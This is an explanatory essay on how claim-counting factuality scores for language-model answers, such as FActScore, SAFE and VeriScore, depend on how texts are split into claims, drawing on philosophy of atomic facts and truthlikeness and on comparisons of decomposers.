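# How the counting of claims shapes factuality scores

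## How a factuality score is computed from claims

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that mixes true and false statements. A factuality score is a number that estimates how much of such a text is true, based on how much of it a chosen source of evidence supports. Researchers use these scores to compare models, companies publish them with new releases, and some training methods reward a model for raising its score.

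Most factuality scores for long answers are computed by counting claims, which are short statements that can be checked one at a time. (Papers also call them subclaims, atomic facts or atomic claims.) A decomposer, usually a language model with a written prompt, splits the answer into claims. A verifier then labels each claim supported or not supported by the evidence. If the decomposer extracts T claims and the verifier labels S of them supported, the answer's factual precision is S/T. S alone is called the detail level.

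A grader can mark a short answer, such as the name of Australia's capital, right or wrong without splitting it into claims. A biography is harder to mark. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information each, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. If one error made a whole text false, almost every long answer would fail, and a biography with one wrong date would get the same mark as an invented one. In the paper's opening example, Wikipedia supports 66.7% of the claims in one biography and 10.0% in another, but an all-or-nothing rule gives both a zero. Adding a "partly supported" label does not help much, because annotators tend to disagree about where it begins.

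Scoring whole answers is still useful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports both the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one such error. Someone who plans to rely on every line of an answer may care more about the second figure.

### From a sentence to a fraction

Min and colleagues asked three commercial systems (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI) for biographies of 183 people and had human annotators check them against English Wikipedia. A sentence from a biography of the performer Ylona Garcia can illustrate how the score is computed. It lists three television shows in which she supposedly appeared: ASAP, Wansapanataym Presents and Maalaala Mo Kaya.

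Scoring starts by splitting the text into claims. The Garcia sentence becomes eight: one that she has appeared in various TV shows, three that she appeared in a particular show, three that each of those is a TV show, and one that gives the meaning of ASAP. In the study, InstructGPT drafted the claims and annotators revised them. The annotators split the drafted claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so they often disagreed with InstructGPT about what counts as one claim, even before any facts were checked.

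The next step, decontextualization, rewrites each claim so that a reader can understand and check it without the surrounding text. For example, a checker can't verify "She has appeared in ASAP" without knowing who "she" is. FActScore, the method that Min and colleagues built, skips this step, which works because its verifier looks only at the Wikipedia article on the person named in the prompt. A web search for the same claim would fail because nothing in the claim identifies the person.

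The next step is selection, the decision about which claims count. The annotators could label a claim "Irrelevant", as they did for "Maalaala Mo Kaya is a TV show". The claim is true, but Wikipedia did not support Garcia's appearance in the show, so it does not belong in her biography. A filler claim is a supported claim that does not address the question asked. A trivial claim, such as "she is a person", is almost certain to be true of anything in the domain. Padding means adding trivial, repeated or filler claims, whether or not anyone intended to raise the score.

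The next steps are retrieval and verification, which *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) describes for the automated version of FActScore. For each claim, a retriever searches a stored copy of Wikipedia using the person's name plus the claim, and returns the five most relevant passages. A language model receives the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?", and the program takes the first "True" or "False" in the reply as the verdict. In the Garcia example, humans checked the claims instead, and judged four supported, two not supported and two irrelevant.

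The final step is to divide the number of supported claims by the total, which may or may not include irrelevant claims. The sentence scores 4/8, or 50%, if they are included and 4/6, or 67%, if they are not. The published totals show that Min and colleagues included them. They list 50.0% of ChatGPT's output as supported, 27.5% as not supported, 8.3% as irrelevant and 14.2% as refusals to answer. ChatGPT's score of 58.3% is 50.0 divided by 85.8, which is everything except the refusals. Leaving out the irrelevant claims would raise ChatGPT's score to roughly 65% and PerplexityAI's from 71.5% to about 85%. PerplexityAI gains more because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

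The choice of verifier can matter as much. With InstructGPT as the decomposer, FActScore for one set of GPT-4 biographies was 73.1% when ChatGPT was the verifier and 59.9% when the verifier was a smaller open model combined with a word-likelihood test. Lage and Ostermann replaced both the decomposer and the verifier with openly available models and got 50.1%. Across ten language models, however, their scores correlate above 0.99 with those from each of the two original versions. These results suggest that FActScore is fairly reliable for ranking models that differ a lot, but much less reliable for estimating what share of a model's claims is false.

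A verifier can also misjudge individual claims and still produce an accurate total if its errors cancel out. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual claims better than the smaller model did, but its mistakes were mostly accepting unsupported claims. The smaller model's errors roughly cancelled out. On biographies written by ChatGPT, the smaller model's total was within half a point of the human score, while the ChatGPT verifier's was about seven points too high.

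### FActScore's definition and its three assumptions

In slightly simplified notation, Min and colleagues define the score in two lines:

$$f(y) = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_T}{T} = \frac{S}{T}$$

$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{f(y_1) + f(y_2) + \dots + f(y_N)}{N}$$

Here y is one answer, T is the number of claims in it, and 𝒞 is the knowledge source. Each s equals 1 if 𝒞 supports the claim and 0 otherwise, so f(y) is S/T, the fraction of the answer's claims that 𝒞 supports. The second line averages f over the N answers the model gave, leaving out the prompts it refused. The score measures support from 𝒞 rather than truth in general, so a different 𝒞 can give a different score.

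The definition rests on three stated assumptions, and the same study contains cases that strain two of them.

One assumption is that everyone given the same claim and source would agree on whether the source supports the claim. Agreement between pairs of annotators was high, at 96% of labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. But about 70% of the disagreements came from claims that were open to argument, and only a minority came from carelessness. For example, it is debatable whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. His Wikipedia article has "(inventor)" in its title because of the metal detector, but he commercialized a device that already existed.

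Another is that every claim carries equal weight. A wrong cause of death costs a biography exactly as much as a wrong middle name.

The last assumption is that the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. This is usually true of Wikipedia. But it gave both 2008 and 2009 as the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See, so a claim with either date is supported or contradicted depending on which passage the retriever fetches.

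Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold reasonably well there, and they warn against using the score on nuanced or contested material. A claim can also be marked unsupported only because Wikipedia doesn't mention it. When they searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people, they found support for three. The score also doesn't penalize omissions, so an answer with a single safe sentence can score 100%. They therefore recommend reporting the number of claims per answer and the refusal rate alongside the score.

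### What SAFE and VeriScore changed

Two methods from 2024 extended the pipeline beyond biographies. One of them, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) by Jerry Wei and colleagues, checks claims with Google Search instead of a fixed Wikipedia article. SAFE keeps FActScore's splitting prompt almost unchanged but adds two steps before the search. In the revision step, a language model replaces vague references such as "she" in each claim, because a search needs to specify whom the claim is about. In the relevance check, a model decides whether the claim is worth verifying.

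*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) identifies problems with SAFE's extraction and relevance check. SAFE extracted 211 claims from five texts. The relevance check removed 11% of them, but more than half of the removed claims were relevant. SAFE also extracted claims that no evidence could settle, such as "I am 1000% better", and trivial ones, such as "3.2 is a number".

VeriScore selects claims as it extracts them. It keeps only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it. It leaves out advice, opinion and fiction. It works through the answer one sentence at a time, but it also sees up to three sentences before and one after, plus the user's question if there is one. This lets it replace "she" with "Ylona Garcia" during extraction, without a separate revision step. Three human raters compared VeriScore's claim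 lists with SAFE's, with SAFE's relevance check switched off, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. The margin is less surprising than it looks, because the raters were asked to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which VeriScore is designed to produce.

VeriScore searches Google for each claim and keeps the title, link and snippet of up to ten results. It counts a claim as supported only if the results support every part of it and contradict none. All other claims are labelled "unsupported", including those the results neither support nor contradict. Annotators who checked 320 claims against the search results found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. An answer that scores 55% under VeriScore may therefore contain very few claims known to be false.

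Later work bears this out. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used VeriScore to compare five methods of training models to be more factual, partly on FActScore's biography prompts. Two of the authors also labelled 300 claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, which suggests that VeriScore, if anything, underestimates precision. The team then rechecked the biography claims against each subject's Wikipedia article. This change of evidence source affected the scores more than the training did. Precision fell by about twenty points for the methods that wrote long answers, and the order of the methods changed.

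All three methods are still used, though sometimes only in part. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main metric, and *ElementCheck* (2026) uses SAFE and VeriScore as baselines. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that search the web and write reports, scores factuality as correct claims divided by extracted claims, the same S/T ratio. According to *EAVer* (2026), recent systems mostly improve how flexibly the verifier searches or how fast it runs. *VeriFastScore* (2025), for example, is a faster version of VeriScore.

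Scores that carry the same benchmark name can be computed differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on FActScore's prompts and on LongFact, the question set released with SAFE, but OpenAI used only the questions and scored the answers with its own method. Its o3 model lists the claims relevant to the prompt, and other copies of o3 check them in batches of ten with a web browser, marking each one true, false or unsure. Subtracting the resulting error rate from 100% therefore doesn't give a score comparable to a 2023 FActScore, even when the prompts are identical.

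### One sentence, several scores

All of these methods take the decomposer's list of claims as given. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) examined the decomposition step and found that FActScore changes with the decomposer even when the biographies stay the same. They use one sentence to illustrate how a split can go wrong: "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic."

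Babbage was an English mathematician, philosopher and engineer, and was neither a food critic nor a dancer. An error-free verifier with these facts would score the example splits as follows.

| Claims extracted about Babbage | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| French mathematician; philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| mathematician; philosopher; food critic; French | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| mathematician | 1 of 1 | 100% |
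| mathematician; philosopher; engineer; dancer; food critic; French | 3 of 6 | 50% |

The two-claim split has low atomicity, meaning that the decomposer splits the text less finely and each claim holds more information. Each claim combines something true with something false and fails as a whole, as in the all-or-nothing verdict but on a smaller scale. The one-claim split has low coverage, the extent to which the extracted claims include everything the text says, and it scores perfectly because it leaves out both errors. In the six-claim split, the decomposer made up an engineer and a dancer. One of these additions happens to be true and the other false, so the score matches that of the four-claim split by luck.

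Finer splitting can raise or lower a score, depending on how the true and false parts are grouped into claims. Suppose a decomposer had produced "French food critic", "mathematician" and "philosopher". "French" and "food critic" are both false but count as one claim, so the sentence scores 2 of 3, or 67%. Splitting them into separate claims lowers the score to 2 of 4, or 50%.

Computing S/T requires deciding what counts as one claim, which decomposer splits the text into claims, how much context each claim carries, and which claims stay in the count. People often make these decisions by accepting a default. Two more choices come after the division. The first is the value of K in F1@K, which SAFE and VeriScore use because precision alone rewards saying little. F1@K is the harmonic mean of factual precision and a recall term that reaches its maximum at K supported claims. The second is how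 to combine the scores of many answers into one number. FActScore gives each answered prompt the same weight, so a claim in a ten-claim biography counts four times as much as a claim in a forty-claim one.

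## Whether a text contains a definite number of claims

Factual precision has a definite value only if T, the number of claims, has one. If two people count the eggs in a box and get different totals, they can find out who made the mistake, but if one decomposer takes four claims from a sentence and another takes six, it is much less clear that either is wrong. Philosophers worked on versions of this problem long before chatbots. Some hoped to break every statement into its smallest parts, and others wanted to measure how close a false theory comes to the truth. They found no counting method that a decomposer could simply adopt, but their attempts show fairly precisely where the difficulty lies.

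### Russell's and Wittgenstein's smallest statements

Factuality researchers took the term "atomic fact" from Bertrand Russell. In *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, lectures published from 1918, Russell argued that analysis can reach the simplest components of the world "in theory, if not in practice". He defined an atomic fact as one thing having a quality or several things standing in a relation. "This is white" expresses an atomic fact, and so does "A gives B to C", which relates three things. A statement that expresses such a fact is an atomic proposition. Wanner and colleagues point out that the modern usage differs slightly, because factuality papers use "atomic fact" for the statement itself, while Russell used it for a condition of the world that makes statements true or false.

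Ordinary texts contain no atomic propositions by Russell's definition, so counting them cannot give T. An atomic proposition has to name the things it is about, and Russell thought people can name only what they are directly acquainted with. He did not count "Socrates" as a name, because for us it is short for a description such as "the philosopher who drank the hemlock". Almost the only words he did count were "this" and "that", when used for something the speaker is experiencing at the time. He also admitted that analysis might go on forever, although he did not believe it would.

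Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) contains a stronger version of the idea. According to Ian Proops's summary, quoted in Gierlinger's *The Colour-Exclusion Problem* (2006), every proposition has a unique final analysis into elementary propositions. These are independent, so any one could be true or false while all the others stayed the same. If this were right, each text would have a definite set of smallest claims, and no two would overlap. However, Wittgenstein gave no examples of elementary propositions, and colours soon posed a problem for the theory.

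A point in someone's field of vision can't be both red and blue at the same moment, so "red here now" and "blue here now" are not independent. Wittgenstein first assumed that such statements were not elementary and that further analysis would explain the conflict. In *Some Remarks on Logical Form* (1929), he showed why this analysis fails for anything that comes in degrees. Suppose someone tries to split "this has two units of brightness" into two claims of one unit each. If the two claims are the same, stating both still gives only one unit. If they concern different units, it should make sense to ask which of the two a thing with only one unit has, and that question is absurd. He concluded that a statement of degree has no simpler parts and that numbers must appear inside elementary statements.

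Counting claims does not measure how far a false claim is from the truth. "The tower is 300 metres high" counts as one false claim whether the height is wrong by one metre or by two hundred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on truthlikeness, the closeness of a theory to the truth, gives a similar example. There are eight planets, so "there are nine planets" and "there are a thousand planets" are both false, but the first is much closer to the truth.

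Wittgenstein also thought that nobody could predict the form of atomic statements from ordinary grammar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein's Logical Atomism*, he warned a colleague in 1929 that the structure of atomic statements need not resemble that of other statements at all. Decomposers, by contrast, write claims as short, ordinary sentences.

Wanner and colleagues based one of their decomposers partly on Russell's theory. They avoid the colour problem by requiring only that the original sentence makes each claim, not that the claims are independent. This is sensible in practice, but it lets claims overlap. "Babbage was French", "Babbage was a mathematician" and "Babbage was a French mathematician" all meet the weaker requirement. Arguably, "the flag is not blue" and "the flag is not green" also meet it if the original sentence was "the flag is red".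 Wanner and colleagues also chose to leave out claims that a person existed, which is reasonable, although nearly every sentence in a biography implies one.

### Davidson's events

The same decomposer also draws on Donald Davidson's 1967 analysis of action sentences. On his analysis, "Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom with a knife at midnight" means that there was an event that was a buttering of the toast by Jones, it took place in the bathroom, it was done with a knife, and it happened at midnight. Leaving out one or more of the last three clauses gives a sentence that follows from the original, which explains why the original implies that Jones buttered the toast. This implication is harder to explain if the sentence is treated as a single relation between Jones, the toast, the bathroom, the knife and midnight, because "Jones buttered the toast" would then express a different relation,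 between only two things.

The sentence makes one claim on the five-way reading and has four clauses on Davidson's. Later "neo-Davidsonian" versions have six, because they split the first clause into three: the event was a buttering, Jones did it, and the toast was what he buttered. Similarly, "A gives B to C" is one atomic proposition for Russell but has four neo-Davidsonian clauses. Russell told a questioner that one can rewrite a relation with more terms but never with fewer. The neo-Davidsonian analysis gets around this limit by adding the event as an extra thing that every clause describes.

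Davidson wanted to explain which sentences follow from which, not to measure how much information a sentence gives. His clauses also can't always be treated as separate claims, because they all describe the same event. Suppose Jones buttered toast in the bathroom at noon and in the kitchen at midnight. "Jones buttered toast in the bathroom" and "Jones buttered toast at midnight" are both true, but "Jones buttered toast in the bathroom at midnight" is false. If a decomposer extracted only the two shorter claims, the false sentence would score 100%.

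Splitting can lose other information too. Russell observed that a list of every particular fact in the world would still be incomplete without the statement that these are all of them. Similarly, a biography that says "her only novels were" and names two also claims that she wrote no others. If she wrote those two and a third, the sentence is false, but a decomposer that extracts one claim for each named novel will produce only true claims. Some adjectives also depend on their nouns for their meaning. In another of Davidson's examples, Susan takes fifteen hours to cross the English Channel, which is slow for a crossing but fast for a swim. "It was slow" is neither true nor false until someone specifies what it was slow for.

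### Propositions with and without parts

Perhaps the trouble comes from looking at sentences instead of what they mean. One common theory identifies a proposition, the content of a sentence, with the set of possible situations in which it is true. The Stanford entry illustrates this with a tiny world in which it is either hot or not, rainy or not, and windy or not, which gives eight possible states. "It is hot and rainy" is true in two of them, one windy and one still.

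On the theory that a proposition is the set of possible states in which it is true, splitting a proposition means finding larger sets that overlap in exactly those states. "It is hot and rainy" can be split into "it is hot" and "it is rainy", or into "it is hot" and "it is hot if and only if it is rainy". Nothing in the set makes one split better than the other, so a text has definite content but no definite number of claims.

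Counting everything that follows from a text would avoid the choice, but every false text would then score 50%, however many mistakes it contained, and every true text would score 100%. Karl Popper tried something similar when he compared theories by their true and false consequences. False texts score 50% because their true and false consequences pair up. If a false description of the weather has a false consequence, adding "or the weather is as it actually is" to that consequence makes it true. Every true consequence can be paired with a different false one in this way, so exactly half of the consequences are true.

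Some of Popper's successors therefore counted only "relevant" consequences. The most obvious candidates are the smallest ones, such as "it is hot" or "it is not rainy". But "it is hot or rainy" implies none of these, as noted in the Stanford entry, so none of its content is counted. The same would happen to a sentence stating that someone was born in Leeds or York.

Sets of situations are also too coarse for some purposes. "7 + 5 = 12" and "12 = 12" are true in all the same situations, but the first is more informative. Other philosophers therefore hold that propositions have structure, with parts arranged roughly like the words of a sentence. A structured proposition can have a definite number of parts, but that number depends on the theory of structure. For example, "she was a widow" could count as attributing one property to her, or as three claims if the theory unpacks definitions: she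 was a woman, she had married, and her spouse had died.

### Precision as a weighted average

An arbitrary T would do no harm if it cancelled out when S is divided by T. Sometimes it does. Suppose a decomposer takes Tᵢ claims from sentence i, and a share pᵢ of them is supported. Then

$$\frac{S}{T} = \frac{T_1p_1 + T_2p_2 + \dots + T_np_n}{T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_n}$$

Factual precision is the average share of supported claims per sentence, weighted by how many claims the decomposer takes from each sentence. If a text has one entirely true sentence and one entirely false one, its score is the share of all the claims that come from the true sentence.

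| Claims from the true sentence | Claims from the false sentence | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 6 | 2 | 75% |
| 2 | 6 | 25% |

Taking four claims from each sentence instead of two would leave the score at 50%. Finer splitting changes nothing here as long as it multiplies every sentence's count by the same factor. The problem is uneven splitting, which a second version of the formula makes explicit:

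$$\frac{S}{T} = \bar{p} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T_i, p_i)}{\bar{T}}$$

The first term is the plain average of the sentences' supported shares. The covariance in the second term is positive if sentences that yield more claims tend to be more accurate, and negative if they tend to be less accurate. It is probably not zero in most real texts, because the decomposer extracts more claims from a sentence full of names and dates, and such a sentence also contains more details that the writer could get wrong.

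Modest differences in splitting can change a text's score. Suppose eight of a text's ten sentences are entirely true and two are entirely false. If a decomposer takes three claims from each true sentence and two from each false one, the text scores 24 out of 28, or 86%. If it takes two from each true sentence and three from each false one, the text scores 16 out of 22, or 73%.

Giving every sentence equal weight would remove this effect, but the score would then depend on where the writer puts the full stops. It would also leave the other effect of splitting, which is to change pᵢ itself when a claim within the sentence is partly true, as in the example of Babbage the "French mathematician".

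### Miller's weather example

Two texts can swap places in a ranking even if the decomposer takes the same number of claims from each. David Miller showed this in 1974 with an example about the weather, while criticizing attempts to measure how close a theory is to the truth by counting the features it gets right. That calculation is almost the same as S/T.

Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. According to theory A, it is not hot but is rainy and windy. According to theory B, it is not hot, rainy or windy. A gets two features right and B gets none. The weather can also be described with three different features: whether it is hot, whether it is hot if and only if it is rainy, and whether it is hot if and only if it is windy. An "if and only if" statement is true when its two halves are both true or both false, so both statements are true of the actual weather. A gets all three of these features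 wrong, because it combines rain and wind with an absence of heat. B gets only the first wrong, because both "if and only if" statements are true when heat, rain and wind are all absent.

| | Hot, rainy, windy | Correct | Hot, hot iff rainy, hot iff windy | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | yes, yes, yes | | yes, yes, yes | |
| Theory A | no, yes, yes | 2 of 3 | no, no, no | 0 of 3 |
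| Theory B | no, no, no | 0 of 3 | no, yes, yes | 2 of 3 |

"Iff" means "if and only if". Each row describes the same weather in both vocabularies, but the scores of A and B are reversed. Paris and Vencovska (2017) generalize the result in *Translation Invariance and Miller's Weather Example* and work out exactly which complete descriptions can be swapped this way when the vocabulary changes.

The old and new features can each be defined in terms of the other, so logic alone doesn't single out the new ones as artificial compounds. In the Stanford entry, weather is "minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither. Someone who grew up with the words "hot" and "minnesotan" could define "rainy" weather as both hot and minnesotan or neither, and would regard "rainy" as the compound.

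The same reversal can happen with facts that appear in any biography. Suppose a man was born in 1910 and died in 1960, aged fifty. One biography gives his dates as 1900 to 1950, which implies that he died at fifty, and another gives 1900 to 1960, which implies that he died at sixty. Ignoring birthdays, any two of birth year, death year and age at death determine the third, so a decomposer could reasonably list any pair.

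| Claims extracted | "1900 to 1950" | "1900 to 1960" |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth, year of death | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Year of birth, age at death | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Year of death, age at death | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

One reply to Miller is that some vocabularies are better than others because they pick out genuine features of the world, as "hot", "rainy" and "windy" do and "minnesotan" does not. The philosopher David Armstrong thought developed science had to discover which properties are genuine. Critics answer that we could not yet estimate closeness to the truth, because learning that it is raining is a reason to prefer A to B only if rain is a genuine feature, and we might not know whether it is. Defenders can respond that evidence may also help us identify the genuine properties, for example if they are the ones that enter into causes and effects.

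Even if the defenders are right, their reply doesn't help much with choosing a decomposer. Year of birth, year of death and age at death seem about equally natural. The basic terms of physics may be more natural than all three, but they almost never appear in a biography.

Pavel Tichý gave a different reply in 1978. He denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. A is one change away from the truth in the first vocabulary and three changes away in the second. If such distances are part of a possibility's identity, then the two descriptions of A have different meanings and their scores don't conflict. This reply is consistent, but its consequences are hard to accept. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics in terms of mass and position or mass and momentum, and they usually regard these as the same theory. Tichý's reply suggests that they are different theories, and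 that "he was born in 1900 and died in 1950" and "he was born in 1900 and died at fifty" differ in meaning in a way that should affect their accuracy.

A more practical option is to follow the wording of the text. The decomposer then extracts the year from "died in 1950" and the age from "died at fifty". This makes the claim list easier to predict, and the example splits in the previous section work this way. But rewording a text can then change its score without changing its information. In the example above, the first biography scores 0% if it gives the year of death and 50% if it gives the age.

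### Measuring information instead of counting claims

The philosopher Nick Treanor rejects counting altogether. Treanor (2020), in *Perspectivalism About Knowledge and Error*, starts from the observation that people can know more or less and be wrong to a greater or lesser extent. Treanor (2013), in *The Measure of Knowledge*, proposes measuring knowledge by similarity, and argues against measuring it by the number of truths known or by distances between possible worlds.

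Treanor applies related reasoning to trivial truths. He argues that two true sentences of the same length can contain very different amounts of truth. Philosophers often claim that inquiry can't aim simply at truth, because then counting grains of sand would be as worthwhile as physics. Treanor replies that this confuses the complexity of a sentence with the complexity of the truth it expresses. If he is right, "3.2 is a number" adds a full claim to both S and T in a factuality score but hardly any truth to the answer.

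Treanor's *Truth and Epistemic Value* borrows a motto from Wittgenstein's 1915 notebook, where he wonders how to find "the measure of amount-that-is-said" and insists that there is one. Similarity may not be enough to provide this measure, because Miller's example is a problem for similarity too. A resembles the actual weather more than B does in one vocabulary and less in the other, so a defender of the similarity measure would again have to say which features count.

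Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel developed a measure in the early 1950s that is easier to calculate. In their theory of semantic information, a statement is more informative the less probable it is. If P(a) is the probability of statement a, its information in bits is

$$I(a) = -\log_2 P(a)$$

If all eight states of the weather are equally likely, "it is hot" has a probability of one half and carries one bit. A complete description has a probability of one eighth and carries three bits. A statement that must be true carries none. When the probabilities come from data or a language model, researchers usually call this quantity surprisal.

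Surprisal has a property that claim counts lack, which follows from the chain rule of probability:

$$I(a \text{ and } b) = I(a) + I(b \mid a)$$

The last term is the information in b for someone who already knows a. A decomposer can split a statement into as many claims as it likes, and the weights will always add up to the same total, as long as each claim's weight takes the earlier claims into account. Exact repetitions get a weight of zero and trivial claims get a weight close to zero. (Core, a method that a later section covers, uses surprisal weights for this reason.)

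The score can still change, because the verifier gives each claim either all of its weight or none. Suppose that before reading "Babbage was a French mathematician", someone thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that he was a mathematician, a 1 in 16 chance that he was French, and a 1 in 32 chance that he was both. The combined statement carries five bits of information, but only the "mathematician" part is true.

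| Claims, in order | Weights in bits | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| French mathematician | 5 | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| mathematician; French | 2 + 3 | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| French; mathematician | 4 + 1 | 1 of 5 (20%) |

The total is five bits in every row, but the credit depends on whether the decomposer splits the statement and on the order in which it lists the claims. The order matters because, in this example, learning that Babbage was French makes it more likely that he was a mathematician. If the claims were independent, only splitting the statement would affect the credit. Weighting each claim as if it stood alone would remove the effect of order, but the weights would then add up to six bits, one more than the statement contains.

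Surprisal doesn't solve Miller's problem either. If the eight states are equally likely, every feature in both of his vocabularies carries one bit. Theory A therefore contains three bits in both vocabularies, but it gets credit for two in one and none in the other.

A score could avoid this by giving the same result in every vocabulary, but it would lose most of what makes partial credit useful. With the right choice of features, any false state of the weather can take the place of any other. If the states are equally likely, such a score can depend only on how many states a text allows and whether the actual one is among them. Theories A and B each allow a single false state, so they would get the same score. Anyone who thinks A is closer to the truth than B is relying on a particular way of dividing the weather into features.

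### Whether a convention is enough

Perhaps researchers should agree on a decomposer and stop asking how many claims a text really contains. Engineers choose a unit of length and use it consistently, without worrying about whether a table is "really" two metres or about six and a half feet long. Wittgenstein made a similar allowance in 1929, when he described patches of colour by their coordinates. The numbers depend on the choice of axes and unit, but the description is still a good one.

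This is a good reply, but changing the decomposer is different from changing a unit of length. Switching from metres to feet multiplies every length by the same number, so the ratio between two lengths stays the same. S/T would also stay the same if a new decomposer multiplied every claim count by the same number. A new decomposer can instead double the number of claims in one sentence and leave the next unchanged, which can change S/T.

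A consumer price index is a closer comparison. It averages many price changes, and its value depends on how much weight statisticians give to rent, food and fuel. No set of weights is uniquely correct, but the index is still useful because statisticians publish the weights and apply them consistently. In factual precision, by contrast, the weights come from the text being scored, so two answers to the same question can have different weights even under the same decomposer.

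A convention for counting claims therefore has to be specific enough that different people who apply it to the same text get nearly the same list. An instruction to extract "atomic" claims is not enough, because FActScore's annotators often split or merged the claims that InstructGPT had drafted. In practice, the convention has to specify the prompt, the examples in it and the exact version of the language model.

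The list of claims extracted from a text should stay roughly the same when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. Otherwise one model could outscore another just because of its writing style. Researchers could test this by paraphrasing answers that contain known errors and scoring every version. They could also replace a correct date or name with an incorrect one and check that the number of claims stays the same. A decomposer, the tool that splits a text into claims, could pass both tests and still give detailed sentences more weight than simple ones. Users of its counting convention would have to accept that weighting as a decision about what matters in an answer.

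How strict these requirements need to be depends on how people use the score. Nearly any fixed convention might be enough to rank very different models, as the ten-model comparison in the previous section suggests. The choice of convention could determine which of two models ranks first if they are three points apart. A statement such as "90% of this model's claims are true" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the decomposer.

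## Choosing and testing a decomposer

Most people who compute a factuality score probably use the decomposer that comes with the scoring software. Replacing it with another reasonable one usually changes a model's score by a few points, but a bad one can change it by twenty points.

### Six decomposers on the same biographies

The first systematic comparison of decomposers, by Wanner and colleagues, dates from March 2024. They took the biographies Min and colleagues had released, 500 from each of twelve language models, and split them into claims again in several ways. They kept the texts and the verifier fixed, so differences in the scores come from the splitting.

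Five of the decomposers were prompts for GPT-3.5, each with an instruction and at least one example sentence already split into claims. One was FActScore's own prompt. The prompt from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia sentences and their cited sources, produces larger claims. The Russell/Davidson prompt, based on the two philosophers' analyses, produces smaller ones. The sixth decomposer, PredPatt, is a program that derives claims from a grammatical analysis of each sentence.

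| Decomposer | Claims per biography | Claims that the original sentence supports | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell/Davidson prompt | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| Prompt by Chen and colleagues | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |

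The number of claims does not predict the score. The Russell/Davidson prompt extracts more than twice as many claims as the WiCE prompt, yet both give an average score of 33.0%. PredPatt and the FActScore prompt extract almost the same number of claims, but their scores differ by eleven points.

The examples in a prompt had more effect than the instruction. Chen and colleagues' instruction asks the model to split "as much as possible", but with FActScore's examples it produced almost the same number of claims as FActScore's own instruction. The Russell/Davidson prompt uses the same example sentences, split more finely by hand, and produced a third more claims. Anyone who adapts a prompt should therefore read its examples closely. One of the Russell/Davidson examples gives 2009 as the release year of the film *Parasite*, although the sentence being split has 2019.

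### Equal averages and different rankings

The Russell/Davidson and WiCE prompts give matching averages but different results for individual models. Alpaca and Vicuna in this table are openly available models from 2023.

| Model | Russell/Davidson | WiCE | PredPatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.1% | 54.8% | 35.6% |
| ChatGPT | 48.2% | 51.4% | 36.8% |
| Alpaca 65B | 44.0% | 42.8% | 36.5% |
| InstructGPT | 40.1% | 43.2% | 31.5% |
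| Alpaca 13B | 38.9% | 35.1% | 30.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 35.0% | 33.7% | 27.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 32.4% | 34.0% | 21.7% |

InstructGPT and Alpaca 65B swap places between the first two columns, as do Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B. The other eight models keep their positions. The gaps between models change more than their ranking. GPT-4 leads Alpaca 13B by 12 points with one prompt and by 20 with the other.

The WiCE prompt lowers the scores of all three Alpaca models. This probably has more to do with FActScore's length penalty, which reduces the score of answers with few claims, than with the models' accuracy. Alpaca's biographies are short, with about 22 claims each under the Russell/Davidson prompt and 11 under the WiCE prompt, so the coarser split exposes more of them to the penalty.

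Wanner and colleagues also recomputed the scores after removing every claim that the original sentence did not support, and the results fit this explanation. With the WiCE prompt, the filtering removed fewer than 1% of Alpaca 13B's claims but raised its score from 35.1% to 40.2%, far more than the lost claims could explain. The recomputed scores seem to leave out the length penalty, and by these scores Alpaca 65B ranks above InstructGPT with both prompts. Any threshold on the number of claims, including the K in F1@K, needs to be reset when the decomposer changes.

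PredPatt changes the ranking more, moving GPT-4 to third place behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B. The program looks for predicates and the things they apply to, and a language model then turns these fragments into sentences. Some of the results are absurd. "Civil rights" became "Rights are civil", and a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's bachelor's and master's degrees produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree." The program also misses anything a sentence implies without a matching grammatical structure.

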